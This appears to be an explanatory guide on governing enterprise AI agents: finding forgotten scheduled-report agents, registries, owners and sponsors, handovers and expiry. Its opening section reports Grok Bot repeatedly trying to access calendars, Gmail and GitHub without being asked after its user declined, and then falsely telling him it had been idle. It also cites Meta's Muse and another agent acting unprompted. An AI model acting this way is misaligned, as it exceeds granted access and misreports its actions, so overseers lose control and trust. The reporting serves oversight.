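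An employee asked his bot to look at his calendar. Hours later, without being asked, the bot tried to read it again at 18:50 and 19:40, then three more times the next day, according to Buzzarena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation*. NewCore investigated and set up a second bot on another employee's account.

That employee refused the bot's offer of a daily summary, closed the program and shut his laptop. The bot runs on remote servers, so it was still able to try to reach a calendar twice that evening. On the fourth day he gave it several limited jobs and approved each access request from his phone. SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié* lists four further offers of help he declined that afternoon, including a morning summary and a nightly count of code changes. After one refusal the bot replied, "I won't set that up,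 and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins."

NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) describes a bot that tried to open Google Calendar at 7:46 one morning, though its last conversation had ended at 16:14 the day before. A minute later it tried Gmail and the code-hosting site GitHub, and it made 12 requests that morning. Two bots on separate accounts made 31 requests in five days. A gateway blocked all of them, so neither bot reached any data in these attempts.

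According to the more detailed accounts, the owner turned down four specific offers, but the requests came from a separate feature in which xAI's servers wake the bot to look for useful work. His refusals had no effect on that feature. NewCore's blog made the broader claim that he had told the bot four times not to act on its own, as quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Even an explicit typed order can fail, as Summer Yue of Meta found when her agent kept deleting her email, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

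Late that afternoon, the employee asked the bot what it had been doing. It checked its history and replied that it had contacted none of the applications and had been idle overnight. This was false, but the bot may not have been lying. According to SocialMag, NewCore thinks the background runs were probably missing from the history the bot could read. The same gap would mislead a colleague who inherited an agent and asked it what it routinely does.

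NewCore reported its findings to xAI on 4 November 2026. The next day xAI's support team confirmed that the product was meant to work this way, and that neither users nor administrators could turn the feature off. On 12 November xAI gave administrators a setting to disable the feature, but left it on by default. When the product launched in August, eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* had already noted that the company had published no documentation specific to the bot on action logs, approval policies or how it stores and deletes saved routines.

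NewCore sells the kind of gateway that caught the requests, and nobody has publicly verified its logs. The company's detailed findings cover only two accounts, although it says it saw the same check-ins on several others. According to Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, all 31 requests were attempts to read, even though the connected applications also allowed the bot to send and edit. Since no request succeeded, the experiment does not show what the bot would have done with the data, or whether it would have made the same number of requests if the early ones had gone through.

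Both bots had owners when they made the requests, so naming an owner would not have prevented them. A gateway stopped them because it treated an unanswered approval request as a refusal. That rule would work just as well for an agent without an owner, whose approval requests would go to a phone that nobody answers. Without such a gateway, the requests would have succeeded wherever the connections allowed it, and the owners' chat histories would not have recorded them.

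### What the runs cost

A finance department might hope to find forgotten agents through their bills. Model providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long, with separate prices for tokens read and tokens written. If a run reads 200,000 tokens at $2 per million and writes 2,000 at $10 per million, it costs $0.40 for reading and $0.02 for writing, or $0.42 in total.

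| Schedule | Runs a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 52 | $21.84 |
| Daily | 365 | $153.30 |
| Hourly | 8,760 | $3,679.20 |
| Every ten minutes | 52,560 | $22,075.20 |

An alert set at $100 a month would catch the hourly agent, which costs about $307 a month, but not the weekly one, which costs $1.82 a month. Prices differ widely between models and change often, but even with a model five times as expensive, the weekly agent would cost only about $109 a year.

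The token count is easy to underestimate because an agent that takes ten steps may send much of the same material to the model ten times, although many providers charge less for repeated text. Nearly all of the cost in this example comes from the text the agent reads, so a shorter report would save almost nothing, but a growing ticket archive could raise the bill even if the schedule stays the same. If the company pays a fixed fee per employee or buys credits in bulk, the agent may never appear as a separate item on the bill.

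The time people spend reading a weekly report costs far more than the model does, but it doesn't appear on the AI provider's invoice. If 40 people each spend two minutes on the report every week, they use about 69 hours a year. That may be a good use of their time if the figures are right and somebody needs them.

### How much harm orphaned reports do

Many orphaned reports may go unread. People filter recurring emails into folders and mute busy channels, and a wrong figure that nobody sees does no damage. If so, the Monday report wastes about $22 a year, and a company that spends a day tracking it down loses more money than it saves. There is little documented harm from orphaned reporting agents specifically. Mac's agents and NewCore's bots all had owners, and NewCore's gateway stopped every request before it reached any data.

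Two incidents are also weak evidence of how often agents go wrong. Grok Bot had 418,000 weekly users by 14 September 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure that PYMNTS cites. Most of them may have had no trouble, and nobody has published a failure rate.

The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, believes there are probably many more incidents that never come out for each one that becomes public. He was speaking of AI agents in general and gave no count. His view is plausible because, according to the same article, Reuters found more than 24 internal posts at Meta describing unprompted actions by Muse that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. Meta called Muse's access to private messages and its unprompted behaviour "isolated incidents".

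Errors in routine reports are even less likely to become public. Bank balances in a Slack channel are obviously out of place, but an urgent-ticket count that is too low looks like good news. If the count leads a manager to put one person too few on the support desk, the resulting delays will have several possible explanations, and few people would think to check a report from May. Documented cases may therefore be scarce because such harm is rare, or because organisations seldom trace it back to a report.

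A report can cause harm even if nobody reads it, because the agent behind it is still running. The Monday agent still uses a working login to open every new support ticket, and it would still act on text planted in one. Someone may also start reading the reports later. A new manager who finds the channel in the autumn will see months of regular reports and may reasonably assume that somebody has been checking them.

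## Finding the agents and deciding which to deal with first

The analyst's former employer can't decide what to do about the Monday report until somebody there knows it exists. It probably has others like it, since 82% of respondents in the survey for Token Security had found at least one unknown agent within a year. The search should begin with the agent platforms, which list agents by name. Accounts, scheduled jobs, messages and bills contain only traces of agents, and someone has to work out which agent left each one.

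### Agent platforms

On OpenAI's platform, an administrator can use the admin console to see which agents exist. OpenAI says its Compliance API, an interface for exporting records, provides the full configuration of every agent, every change to it and a trace of every run. The team directory that employees browse is a poor substitute, because a builder can keep an agent private or share it only by link. To find recurring reports, the administrator can start with the exported records of triggers that people have created, changed or deleted.

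Another program can also start an OpenAI agent, and the schedule may then exist only in that program. The program needs an access token, which OpenAI tells customers to create in ChatGPT's admin settings, so the tokens there can help identify agents started this way.

The Microsoft 365 admin center lists agents from Copilot Studio, SharePoint and Microsoft's other agent-building tools, along with agents on outside platforms that the customer has connected. The summary page shows only the five most used platforms, so an administrator has to open the full registry to see the rest. Unpublished drafts appear only if they come from Copilot Studio.

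Microsoft's "active users" measure is misleading for agents that send scheduled reports, because it counts only people who sent the agent a prompt in the last 30 days. An agent that sends a report to 40 people every Monday could have no active users, so it would look abandoned to an administrator who ranked agents by this measure.

The console also lists agents without owners, and Microsoft says in separate guidance that these include agents whose creators have left the organisation. That contradicts Obsidian's claim that the platform cannot detect such agents, at least for those in the registry. But if the analyst had only moved to the pricing team, the registry would presumably still list her as the owner.

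Microsoft used to show agents in several portals. It retired the list in Entra, its directory product, on 1 May 2026 (*Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*), and its *Agent registry convergence* presents Agent 365 as the single inventory. Counts may still differ. *From four admin portals to one Microsoft 365 agent inventory*, a September 2026 blog post by the software vendor Orchestry, describes four portals with four different totals. It also says that SharePoint agents are files in document libraries, so finding them means searching every site. Microsoft's documentation includes SharePoint agents in the registry, but an administrator should check that a few known ones appear there before relying on it.

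Colleagues can't browse one another's scheduled tasks in Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes an export of session content and metadata for Enterprise customers. An administrator could search the export for sessions that start at the same time each day or week. The export became generally available for Cowork on 26 August 2026, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), but Anthropic's separate audit log still doesn't cover Cowork.

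Employees can also run scheduled reports from personal accounts, which the company's consoles don't cover. For example, Cowork was open to all paying Claude subscribers, according to The Decoder's article *Claude's Cowork desktop app now runs scheduled tasks*.

### Accounts, scheduled jobs and laptops

The company directory lists software accounts and the permissions that employees have granted to outside applications. An administrator can use it to find applications that are allowed to read mailboxes or send email, and service accounts that nobody claims. An account that logs in every Monday at 07:00 and at no other time probably belongs to software. According to Microsoft, Entra now gives new agents their own identities, which makes those agents easy to count. Older agents are harder to tell apart, because thirty of them may share one permission granted to ChatGPT. Keys issued by a database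 may not appear in the directory.

Scheduled jobs on the company's servers and in automation tools can start agents that have no schedule on an agent platform. An administrator can search the job definitions for the web addresses of model providers and for the address that triggers an OpenAI agent. This search misses a job if the address is in a separate program that the job starts.

Laptops are harder to search. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that a home-made agent can be a script of a few dozen lines, which a software inventory misses because it has no installer. Network logs show an encrypted connection but not the program that opened it, and they show nothing if the model runs on the laptop.

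Canale and Soulis built a Windows detector that looks for programs that both connect to a known AI service and run commands. It combines this with evidence from settings and installed software. They tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads, five times each. It detected every agent in most runs and never flagged a program that behaved like an agent but connected to a non-AI service. Two simpler rules that ignored which service a program used flagged all such programs. The detector caught an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three.

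An agent that reports weekly is even harder to detect. If its report takes three minutes to run and the detector scans once an hour at a random minute, the detector has a 5% chance of catching it each week. Over 52 weeks, the chance of catching it at least once is about 93%. But if the scan always starts at half past the hour, it will miss the 07:00 run every week. Logs that continuously record new processes and connections would avoid this problem, though Canale and Soulis did not test them.

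The detector also can't inspect virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a real one. Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* says local Cowork sessions run code in one, so an administrator may learn that the Claude app is installed but not what it runs. Microsoft (2026) announced its own way to discover agents on Windows devices. It starts with OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines, with GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code to follow, but a search for named products won't find a home-made script.

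For orphaned reports, missing an agent that runs on a laptop matters less than missing one that runs in the cloud, because the laptop agent normally stops when IT collects the laptop. It can keep running if its builder changes jobs within the company and keeps the laptop.

### Messages, gateways, bills and recipients

Mail and chat records are a good place to look for agents that the platforms don't list, because a recurring-report agent has to deliver its report somewhere. An administrator can take three months of records, without the message text, and group them by sender, subject and recipients. If the messages in a group arrive at regular intervals, within a few minutes of the same time, they may come from an agent. Some will turn out to come from scripts, dashboard subscriptions or a person who writes to the team every Monday.

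The search should include incoming mail, because a report from an employee's personal account arrives from outside. It will probably miss agents that respond to irregular events or save their reports to a shared document. Three months is also too short to show that a quarterly report repeats.

A gateway, like the one NewCore used, records the requests that agents make to other systems. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends sending agents through one and watching for sudden jumps in activity, unusually large data pulls and repeated refusals. An agent that sends a weekly report and works normally may show none of these signs, so anyone compiling an inventory should also look for small, regular sets of requests. The gateway has no record of agents that don't go through it. For example, an agent in OpenAI's cloud that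 reads tickets from another company's cloud may never use the employer's network.

Bills can show that a department pays a model provider directly, and expense claims can reveal subscriptions to personal accounts. They rarely identify a single agent, and the cost of one as cheap as the Monday report would be hard to notice in a larger total. As of April 2026, OpenAI's workspace settings showed the total credits used by all of a customer's workspace agents, and OpenAI had promised a breakdown by agent.

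Finally, the company can ask employees which regular reports they receive without knowing who produces them, and which of those they would miss. Their answers can reveal an agent that runs on a personal account and appears in none of the company's systems. Asking the people who built the agents to come forward is less reliable. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people cited by Canale and Soulis, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI. Recipients have less reason to keep quiet, but they may have filtered the report into a folder and forgotten it.

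### What to record about each agent

Each agent needs an entry in the registry, the organisation's authoritative list. In April, a month after the analyst left, the entry for the Monday report might look like this:

| Field | Monday report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Weekly summary of support demand and sales |
| Owner | None since March |
| Sponsor | Head of support, not yet confirmed |
| Trigger | Schedule, Mondays at 07:00 |
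| Connections | Support tickets, read only, through a service account; sales database, read only, through the analyst's login; chat and email, able to send |
| Recipients | One chat channel and 40 addresses; finance copies one figure into its forecast |
| Model | Name and version, with the date of the last change |
| Last review | None |
| How to stop it | The console to use, who has permission, and whom to warn first |

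Some published proposals for agent records are instead meant to help software find agents it can use. In the simplest registries that *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares, a record gives an agent's name, network address and basic capabilities. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) adds evaluation scores and a status, and its search returns only agents marked as published. Marking an agent as deprecated therefore hides it from other agents, but would not stop the Monday report, which starts on a schedule without a search.

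Proposals about oversight match the table more closely. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) calls for administrators to be able to look up an agent's name, identifier, owner and permissions, and to pause or terminate it. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about small and medium-sized companies, lists a business owner and a technical owner (roughly the sponsor and owner here), a purpose statement, risk and data classifications, and a kill switch. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes giving every active agent an expiry date.

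*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues that an inventory of what agents are allowed to do is missing. The connections field should therefore include permissions as well as system names. *AgentFacts* (2025) gives the example of a financial analysis agent that may read certain databases, write to draft report templates and run approved tools. Anyone reading that entry can tell that the agent is not allowed to publish a final report.

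Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) first wanted a basic inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they are and whether they are active. They also wanted a more detailed card for each agent, including its inputs and outputs. For an agent that sends reports, "outputs" is too vague. The registry should name the recipients, because they see the data and need to be warned before the report is stopped.

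*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record in which the model's name and version are required but the date of the last security review is optional. A company looking for neglected agents should require the review date too, and look more closely at any agent without one.

Completing the registry doesn't correct any problems by itself. Prakash and colleagues simulated hospitals over six months, and those with only a registry never reached the second of four maturity levels. This result largely follows from their assumption that a registry would detect few problems other than duplicate and ownerless agents. They also assumed that each agent has a 5% chance of losing its owner each month. At that rate, about 46% of agents would lose their registered owner within a year, so the owner field would need frequent checks.

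### Estimating how many agents remain hidden

Suppose the consoles list 120 recurring-report agents, the search of outgoing messages finds 90, and 60 appear on both lists. The company knows of 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 agents. It can use the overlap to estimate how many it has missed. The message search found 60 of the 120 agents on the consoles, or half. If it found half of all the company's agents, then its 90 are half of the total:

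120 × 90 / 60 = 180

About 30 agents would then remain unseen. This calculation is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which ecologists use to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that the message search is as likely to find an agent missing from the consoles as one the consoles list. The search found 30 agents missing from the consoles, and the total depends on what share of all the missing agents those 30 are.

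| Share of agents missing from the consoles that the message search finds | Agents missing from the consoles | Total agents |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40 | 160 |
| 50%, as independence implies | 60 | 180 |
| 25% | 120 | 240 |

All three rows fit the same search results. The last row is probably closer to the truth in most companies, which would make 180 an underestimate. An agent on an approved platform is likely to post through an approved chat app, so it is easy to find in both the consoles and the messages, while an agent on a personal account that saves its report to a shared document is hard to find in either. The estimate would be too high if the agents missing from the consoles were unusually easy to find in messages, for example because their builders had to send everything by email.

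Matching errors can also inflate the estimate. If the console calls an agent "Support weekly" but its emails carry the analyst's name, someone may count it twice. With 50 matches instead of 60, the estimate rises to 216. The two lists also have to cover the same kind of agent. If 40 of the 120 console agents only answer questions, they could not appear in the message search. Removing them gives 80 × 90 / 60 = 120 agents, of which the company already knows 110.

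The company can test its estimate by asking recipients which agents send them reports. Suppose they name 24 agents. If the company knows 150 of 180, about 20 of the 24 should already be in its registry. If only 12 are in the registry, the true total may be nearer 300, and the search should continue.

### Deciding which agents to deal with first

A company that has just found 150 agents can't examine them all at once, and it may not need to treat them alike. The research firm Gartner (2026) argues against applying the same controls to every agent, because heavy restrictions on simple agents slow people down and encourage them to build agents out of sight, while light restrictions on more autonomous agents increase the risk of harm. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they identify only after an incident.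 Its press release gives no data or method for this forecast.

Gartner recommends matching controls to four levels of autonomy. Agents at the lowest level only read data and answer the person who asked. Those at the second level draft material for a person to review. Those at the third act once a person has approved each action, and those at the top act on their own. Sending a communication counts as an action, so the agent that sends the Monday report belongs at the top level even though it changes no business records.

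Autonomy alone is a poor way to rank agents that send reports. An agent that posts the canteen menu every morning belongs at the same autonomy level, but Gartner's controls for that level include continuous monitoring and circuit breakers that halt the agent automatically, which would be excessive for a menu. Gartner also warns against confusing an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access.

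A more useful way to triage agents is by the sensitivity of the data they read, the reach and consequences of their reports, and their power to change other systems. The table applies these tests to the Monday report, the canteen agent and an invented agent that chases unpaid invoices every night.

| | Canteen menu | Monday report | Unpaid invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data it reads | Low: a menu anyone may see | Medium: support tickets and sales figures | High: customers' debts and contact details |
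| Reach and consequence | Low: one channel, and a wrong lunch at worst | Medium: 40 readers and a figure in finance's forecast | High: payment demands to customers |
| Power over other systems | Low: posts a message | Low: posts and emails a report | High: can suspend a customer's account |
| Order | Last | Second | First |

An agent's highest rating should determine its place in the queue, because a low rating on one test doesn't cancel a high one on another. For example, an agent that reads salaries and emails a summary to one director has little reach and can't change any records. It should still be near the front, because one misdirected email could disclose everyone's pay.

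An agent's rating should reflect what its connections permit, not only what it usually does. If the canteen agent has a connector that can edit project records, someone should remove that connector before rating the agent as low. Agents that can pass data to each other need a joint rating, because together they can cause a leak that neither has enough access to cause alone, as Shane Mac's agents did.

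Among agents with the same rating, those without an owner should come first. The Monday report would come before an equally sensitive one whose owner reads it every week. If nobody knows what an agent can reach, the company should investigate early but need not stop the agent yet. The canteen agent can wait, but it still needs a registry entry because its low rating may no longer apply once someone gives it another connection.

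## Giving each agent an owner and handing it over when that person leaves

In April the registry still shows no owner for the Monday report. Entering a colleague's name only helps if that colleague can explain what the report is for, change its instructions, see what happened in past runs and stop it. An owner who can't see the runs, for example, can't tell whether last week's sales figures were missing because a login failed or because the model left them out.

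The simplest check is to ask the proposed owner to do each of these things. On OpenAI's platform, editors can rewrite an agent's instructions, but only its owner can set up channels, and builders add schedules on a channel's page. An editor may therefore be unable to pause the Monday run, and the company should find that out before it relies on an editor to do it.

Few people are well placed to do all of this. The head of support has no reason to hold a password to the sales database, and the engineer who could replace that password doesn't know who relies on the figures. Organisations therefore often split the job between an owner and a sponsor. This also limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen account, since neither person holds every permission. But the report can lose one of them without the other noticing.

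### Owners, sponsors and managers in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, the part of its directory that gives agents their own accounts, divides responsibility for an agent between an "owner" and a "sponsor". The owner is a technical administrator, and the sponsor is the business representative who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it. A "manager" is the person the agent reports to in the organisation chart. Microsoft says a manager can be set only on an agent's user account, an extra account that some agents have for services designed for people.

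| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold the role | People and software accounts, but not groups | People and some kinds of group | One person |
| Does Entra require one? | No | Yes, when someone creates the agent identity | No |
| Change settings and credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turn it back on | Yes | No | No |
| Delete it | Yes, including permanently | Yes, but an owner or administrator can restore it | No |
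| Request more access for it | Yes | Yes | Only for its user account |

Microsoft's documentation used to say that sponsors could also re-enable an agent. Microsoft corrected this on 4 September 2026, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a page on a site that tracks changes to the Entra documentation. So if the head of support disables the Monday report by mistake, she has to ask an owner or an administrator to turn it back on. The restriction is sensible because a mistaken shutdown makes a report late, but a mistaken restart may restore access that somebody removed because of a security incident.

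Owners are optional in Entra, so an agent can meet its requirements with a sponsor and no owner. The sponsor can stop the agent, but only an administrator can repair it. Even an Entra owner controls only the agent's identity. Permission to edit the agent's instructions comes from the platform it was built on.

Many sponsors will get the role by default, because when an application creates an agent identity for a user and nobody names a sponsor, that user becomes the sponsor. According to the software consultancy Simform, every new Copilot Studio agent has needed an Entra identity since July 2026, but agents built with Agent Builder, Microsoft's simpler tool, don't use Entra identities. Microsoft expects the sponsor of a published agent to come from the team that uses it. A company should reconsider the sponsor when a trial becomes a regular report. Otherwise, for example, the analyst who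 tried out the agent will still be responsible for a report that the support team reads.

### One person, a deputy or a group

When an agent has a single named owner, everyone knows whom to ask about it. This arrangement fails when the owner is away. If a Monday report goes to the wrong channel while she is on holiday, her colleagues know she is responsible for stopping it but can't reach her. The problem lasts longer if she leaves the organization and nobody updates the registry.

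A deputy can cover for the owner during holidays and after most departures. Suppose an owner and a deputy each have a 5% chance of leaving in any month, the rate Prakash and colleagues assumed, and the company checks its registry every three months. A sole owner has a 14% chance of leaving before the next check, but the chance that both people leave is 2%. The risk of losing both is higher if they work in the same team, because one reorganisation can move them both. Deputies also fail when they have never done the job. A deputy with only edit access, for example, may discover during an incident that he can't stop the agent. Deputies should therefore run the agent for a week while the owner is still around to help.

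A group can remain responsible for an agent after individual members leave. On OpenAI's platform, people gain a group's access to an agent when they join and lose it when they leave, without anyone changing the agent's settings. But a question sent to 12 people can go unanswered because each expects someone else to reply, and some may not know that the group is responsible for the agent. When a group sponsors an agent in Entra, every member gets the sponsor's powers, so any of the 12 could disable the Monday report. The registry can also still list a group after its last member has left.

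The products also limit the roles a group can hold. Entra doesn't accept groups as owners, and as sponsors it accepts only Microsoft 365 groups and groups whose membership follows a rule, such as everyone in the support department. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that Entra has to find out quickly who is responsible for an agent, and that these types of group suit such lookups. OpenAI lets a group edit an agent but not take over the owner's powers.

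A report that people rely on is safest with a named owner, a deputy and a named sponsor. A group address can receive copies of alerts in case all three are away. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of documentation changes, describes a preview feature in Entra that lets administrators require a minimum number of sponsors. A low-stakes report, such as the canteen menu, needs only one named owner.

### Handing over the analyst's agents

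Suppose the analyst's employer had planned for her departure, and her last day was Friday 27 March. Two weeks earlier, her manager lists her agents while she can still correct the list. Entra can show which agents she sponsors, but not those without an Entra identity, so the manager also checks the registry and asks her to open her accounts on the other platforms. They find the Monday report and a monthly summary she built for a pilot that ended last year.

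Each agent needs a new owner who agrees to take it. A colleague in support operations goes through the Monday report's instructions with the departing owner, asks why it leaves out certain tickets, and learns that finance copies one of its figures. He accepts the agent, another colleague agrees to be his deputy, and the head of support confirms that she will be the sponsor. Nobody wants to take over the agent that writes the monthly summary. People must be free to refuse, because a successor who couldn't say no may do nothing with the agent. If nobody has accepted an agent by the owner's last day, the company should treat that as a refusal.

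Next, the colleague moves the connections off personal logins. A database administrator creates a service account for the sales database that can read only the tables the report needs. The other connections are agent-owned, but the colleague still checks which account each one uses.

Transferring a connection's record may not transfer a usable login. In Orqo, a small automation product, a successor inherits the record of a departing member's private key but never sees the key itself (*Removing a Member*). The successor can substitute their own key or delete the connection, but deleting it makes any workflow that depends on it fail at its next run. Substituting a key would keep the report going, but the same problem would return when the successor leaves.

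On Monday 23 March, after the usual report has gone out, he disconnects the analyst's login, changes the recipients to himself and the analyst, and runs the agent again. If her login were still connected, the agent might use it, and he couldn't tell whether the agent works without it. He changes the recipients because a button such as Anthropic's "Run now" starts a real run that could email all 40 people.

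They compare the 12 figures with that morning's report. If the analyst could see sales in every region and the service account can see only two, the query will still run, but the total will be too low. If the ticket counts differ, the model may just have selected different tickets, and the analyst can still explain which ones she meant. Once they have resolved the differences, he restores the distribution list. He checks the report again on 30 March, the first Monday after IT closes her account, because a connection they overlooked may not fail until then.

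The manager stops the monthly summary before 27 March, while the analyst can still say who received it.

People sometimes leave without notice, and then nobody can explain the agent's instructions, as with the real Monday report in April. The company still has to find an owner and a sponsor who accept the report, replace the analyst's login and run a test. The new owner will have to check the figures against the tickets and the sales database rather than last month's report, which may also have been wrong. If nobody accepts the report, the company should stop it.

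### Whether Entra transfers a sponsorship automatically

When an agent's sponsor leaves, the sponsorship transfers automatically to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's overview of agent governance. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the manager may not know about the transfer if the company hasn't set up lifecycle workflows, which are steps that Entra runs when someone joins, moves or leaves. In those companies, the agent keeps its permissions and the manager isn't told that they are now responsible for it.

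Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* describes the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to a workflow for people who move or leave. The task finds the agent identities that the person sponsors and replaces that person with their manager as a sponsor of each one. It works only if the directory lists a manager for that person.

Companies should assume that they need to configure a workflow for the transfer. The task's documentation lists its steps and prerequisite, while the overview doesn't explain how an automatic transfer would happen. Microsoft's June 2026 summary of new features also describes automatic transfer as part of the workflow templates. "Automatic" therefore probably means that nobody has to act once an administrator has set up the workflow.

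The contradiction may be left over from an earlier version. In April 2026 Microsoft listed only two workflow tasks for sponsors, both notification emails, and by May it had added the transfer. Simform also concludes that the transfer depends on the workflow, and it found no documented fallback for when the person leaving has no manager on record. An administrator can check what happens in a given directory by making a test user the sponsor of a harmless agent, removing that user and seeing who is then listed as the sponsor.

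The notification emails are separate tasks, so a workflow with only the transfer wouldn't notify the manager. In Microsoft's sample email, the manager learns that he has taken over the sponsorships but isn't asked whether he accepts them. A company that wants him to accept or decline has to add that step itself. *Control 2.26*, part of an unofficial governance framework for Microsoft's agents, does so with a reassignment task and escalation to a governance lead.

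The manager may also be the wrong person to take over. If the analyst reported to the head of analytics, responsibility for the Monday report would pass to the head of analytics, although the head of support asked for it. If the analyst had moved to the pricing team and HR had already updated her record, the task could make the head of pricing responsible for a support report.

### Moving the agent itself

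Even with a new sponsor in Entra, the agent still needs someone who can edit it. In the Microsoft 365 admin center, an administrator can give an agent from Agent Builder or Copilot Studio a new owner, even if the current one hasn't left. According to Microsoft, the new owner can edit and delete the agent and gets any files the previous owner uploaded. The previous owner loses all access, so the analyst should explain the agent to her successor before an administrator reassigns it.

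Administrators can also reassign orphaned agents through a Copilot Studio API. Microsoft says a new owner with permission to read transcripts can see all the agent's existing ones. These transcripts could help the new owner work out what the agent used to do, but they may also contain data that person has no reason to see. Microsoft doesn't mention stored logins among the things that transfer, so the new owner should check every connection.

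The admin center has a rule that reassigns ownerless Agent Builder agents in bulk to the previous owner's manager. In a walkthrough of the rule, the blogger Pentyala reviews the matching agents, selects some and clicks "Run". An administrator therefore has to start the reassignment, and the previous owner must have a manager on record.

On OpenAI's platform, editors can't transfer ownership, so the analyst should arrange the transfer before she leaves. For some apps, collaborators may be able to attach only the owner's account, so her successor may have to reconnect those apps. If she has already left, a colleague may be able to duplicate the agent and set up the copy's schedule and connections. An administrator then has to stop the original, or 40 people may receive two reports every Monday.

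A scheduled task in Claude Code is tied to one person's Anthropic account, so the analyst's successor has to create a new task and copy her prompt, schedule and choice of connectors while she can still show them to him. If another program starts the task, that program needs the new task's address and token. The company will have to repeat this work when the successor leaves. According to Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*, a customer's most senior administrator can request exports that may contain a user's conversations and files. An export might help someone reconstruct a lost prompt, but they would still have to rebuild the task.

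When an administrator removes a user from Zapier, an automation service, the removal dialog includes an optional field for transferring that person's automations and app connections to a colleague. The field reminds the administrator to choose a new owner before the account is gone, though they can still pick someone who knows nothing about the automations or connections.

### Whether naming an owner is a formality

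Assigning and transferring ownership may do little more than put a name in a field. Ivanti's survey partly supports this concern, since far more respondents reported named owners than clear accountability. A name means less when it is assigned by default. Entra can make someone a sponsor because she created an agent, or because someone who reported to her has left, and she may not know about it in either case.

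The case for naming someone is that it determines who must answer a question or an alert. When an agent's access in Entra is about to expire, the sponsor gets a notice and can ask for an extension. Without an extension, the access ends. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* warns that if an agent has no sponsor or owner, workflows can't notify the right people and incident responders have nobody to contact. Its claim that nobody can request access for such an agent is too strong, because Microsoft's governance overview says the agent can request access itself and an administrator can assign it. Microsoft offers no evidence that agents with sponsors go wrong less often.

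The owner's name matters most when a reader doubts a figure, such as the 58% fall in urgent tickets in May. If the report ends with that name, the reader can write to the owner, who can open the run and see that the agent counted only priority 1 tickets. If the name is only in the registry, the reader probably won't find it. And if the owner never agreed to own the report or can't see its runs, the reader's question will go unanswered.

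A company can estimate how many of its named owners would respond by testing a sample of them. For example, a company with 150 registry entries could choose 20 at random and ask each owner a question about the agent's latest run. If 14 answer correctly within two days, the best estimate is that 70% of all the owners would, although with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The company then needs to talk to the other six owners or replace them.

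## Making agents expire unless someone renews them

A colleague who accepts the Monday report in April may have stopped reading it by October, but his name will still be in the registry. Companies often look for inactivity to find things nobody wants any more. For example, the directory can disable an account that nobody has signed in to for three months. This works because people who leave stop signing in, but a scheduled agent keeps signing in whether or not anyone reads its reports.

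### Why inactivity rules miss a scheduled report

Microsoft has a preview policy for retiring inactive agent identities in Entra. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. Administrators can turn the policy on, choose which agents it covers and name fallback recipients for the notices.

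The policy can catch the Monday report only if a scheduled run doesn't count as activity. The log's summary of the policy doesn't define activity, but Microsoft may measure it by sign-ins, as it does for people's accounts. Entra Diff's *Lifecycle Workflow Templates* (2026) shows a workflow for inactive users that can start after a set number of days without a sign-in, and Microsoft's release notes describe dormant user accounts in the same terms. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* says administrators can view sign-in records for agents in Entra too. If the agent policy also counts days since the last sign-in, every Monday run resets the count, and it never gets near 60.

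Counting people instead would cause the opposite mistake. A policy based on Microsoft's "active users" figure could disable an agent whose report 40 people read every week, because nobody prompts it. An administrator can check what the policy counts by applying it to a harmless test agent that runs weekly and sends its output nowhere. If no notice has arrived after 60 days, scheduled runs probably count as activity.

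The timetable also works badly for some useful reports. An agent that runs on the first day of each quarter goes 90 to 92 days between runs, so the policy could disable it just before its next report. Inactivity rules remain useful for agents that no longer run, such as an abandoned pilot that can still read the sales database.

### Stopping on a date unless someone decides otherwise

The alternative is to give every agent a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. Then nobody has to notice that an agent has lost its owner for it to stop.

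Suppose the analyst renewed the Monday report on 1 January for 180 days and left in March without handing it over. The company could handle the next renewal like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 May | The owner, deputy and sponsor receive a first notice |
| 16 June | They receive a second notice, with a copy to an administrator |
| 30 June | The renewal is due and a 14-day grace period begins; each report now opens with a warning that it will stop on 14 July |
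| 14 July | The schedule stops, but the agent's settings and records remain |

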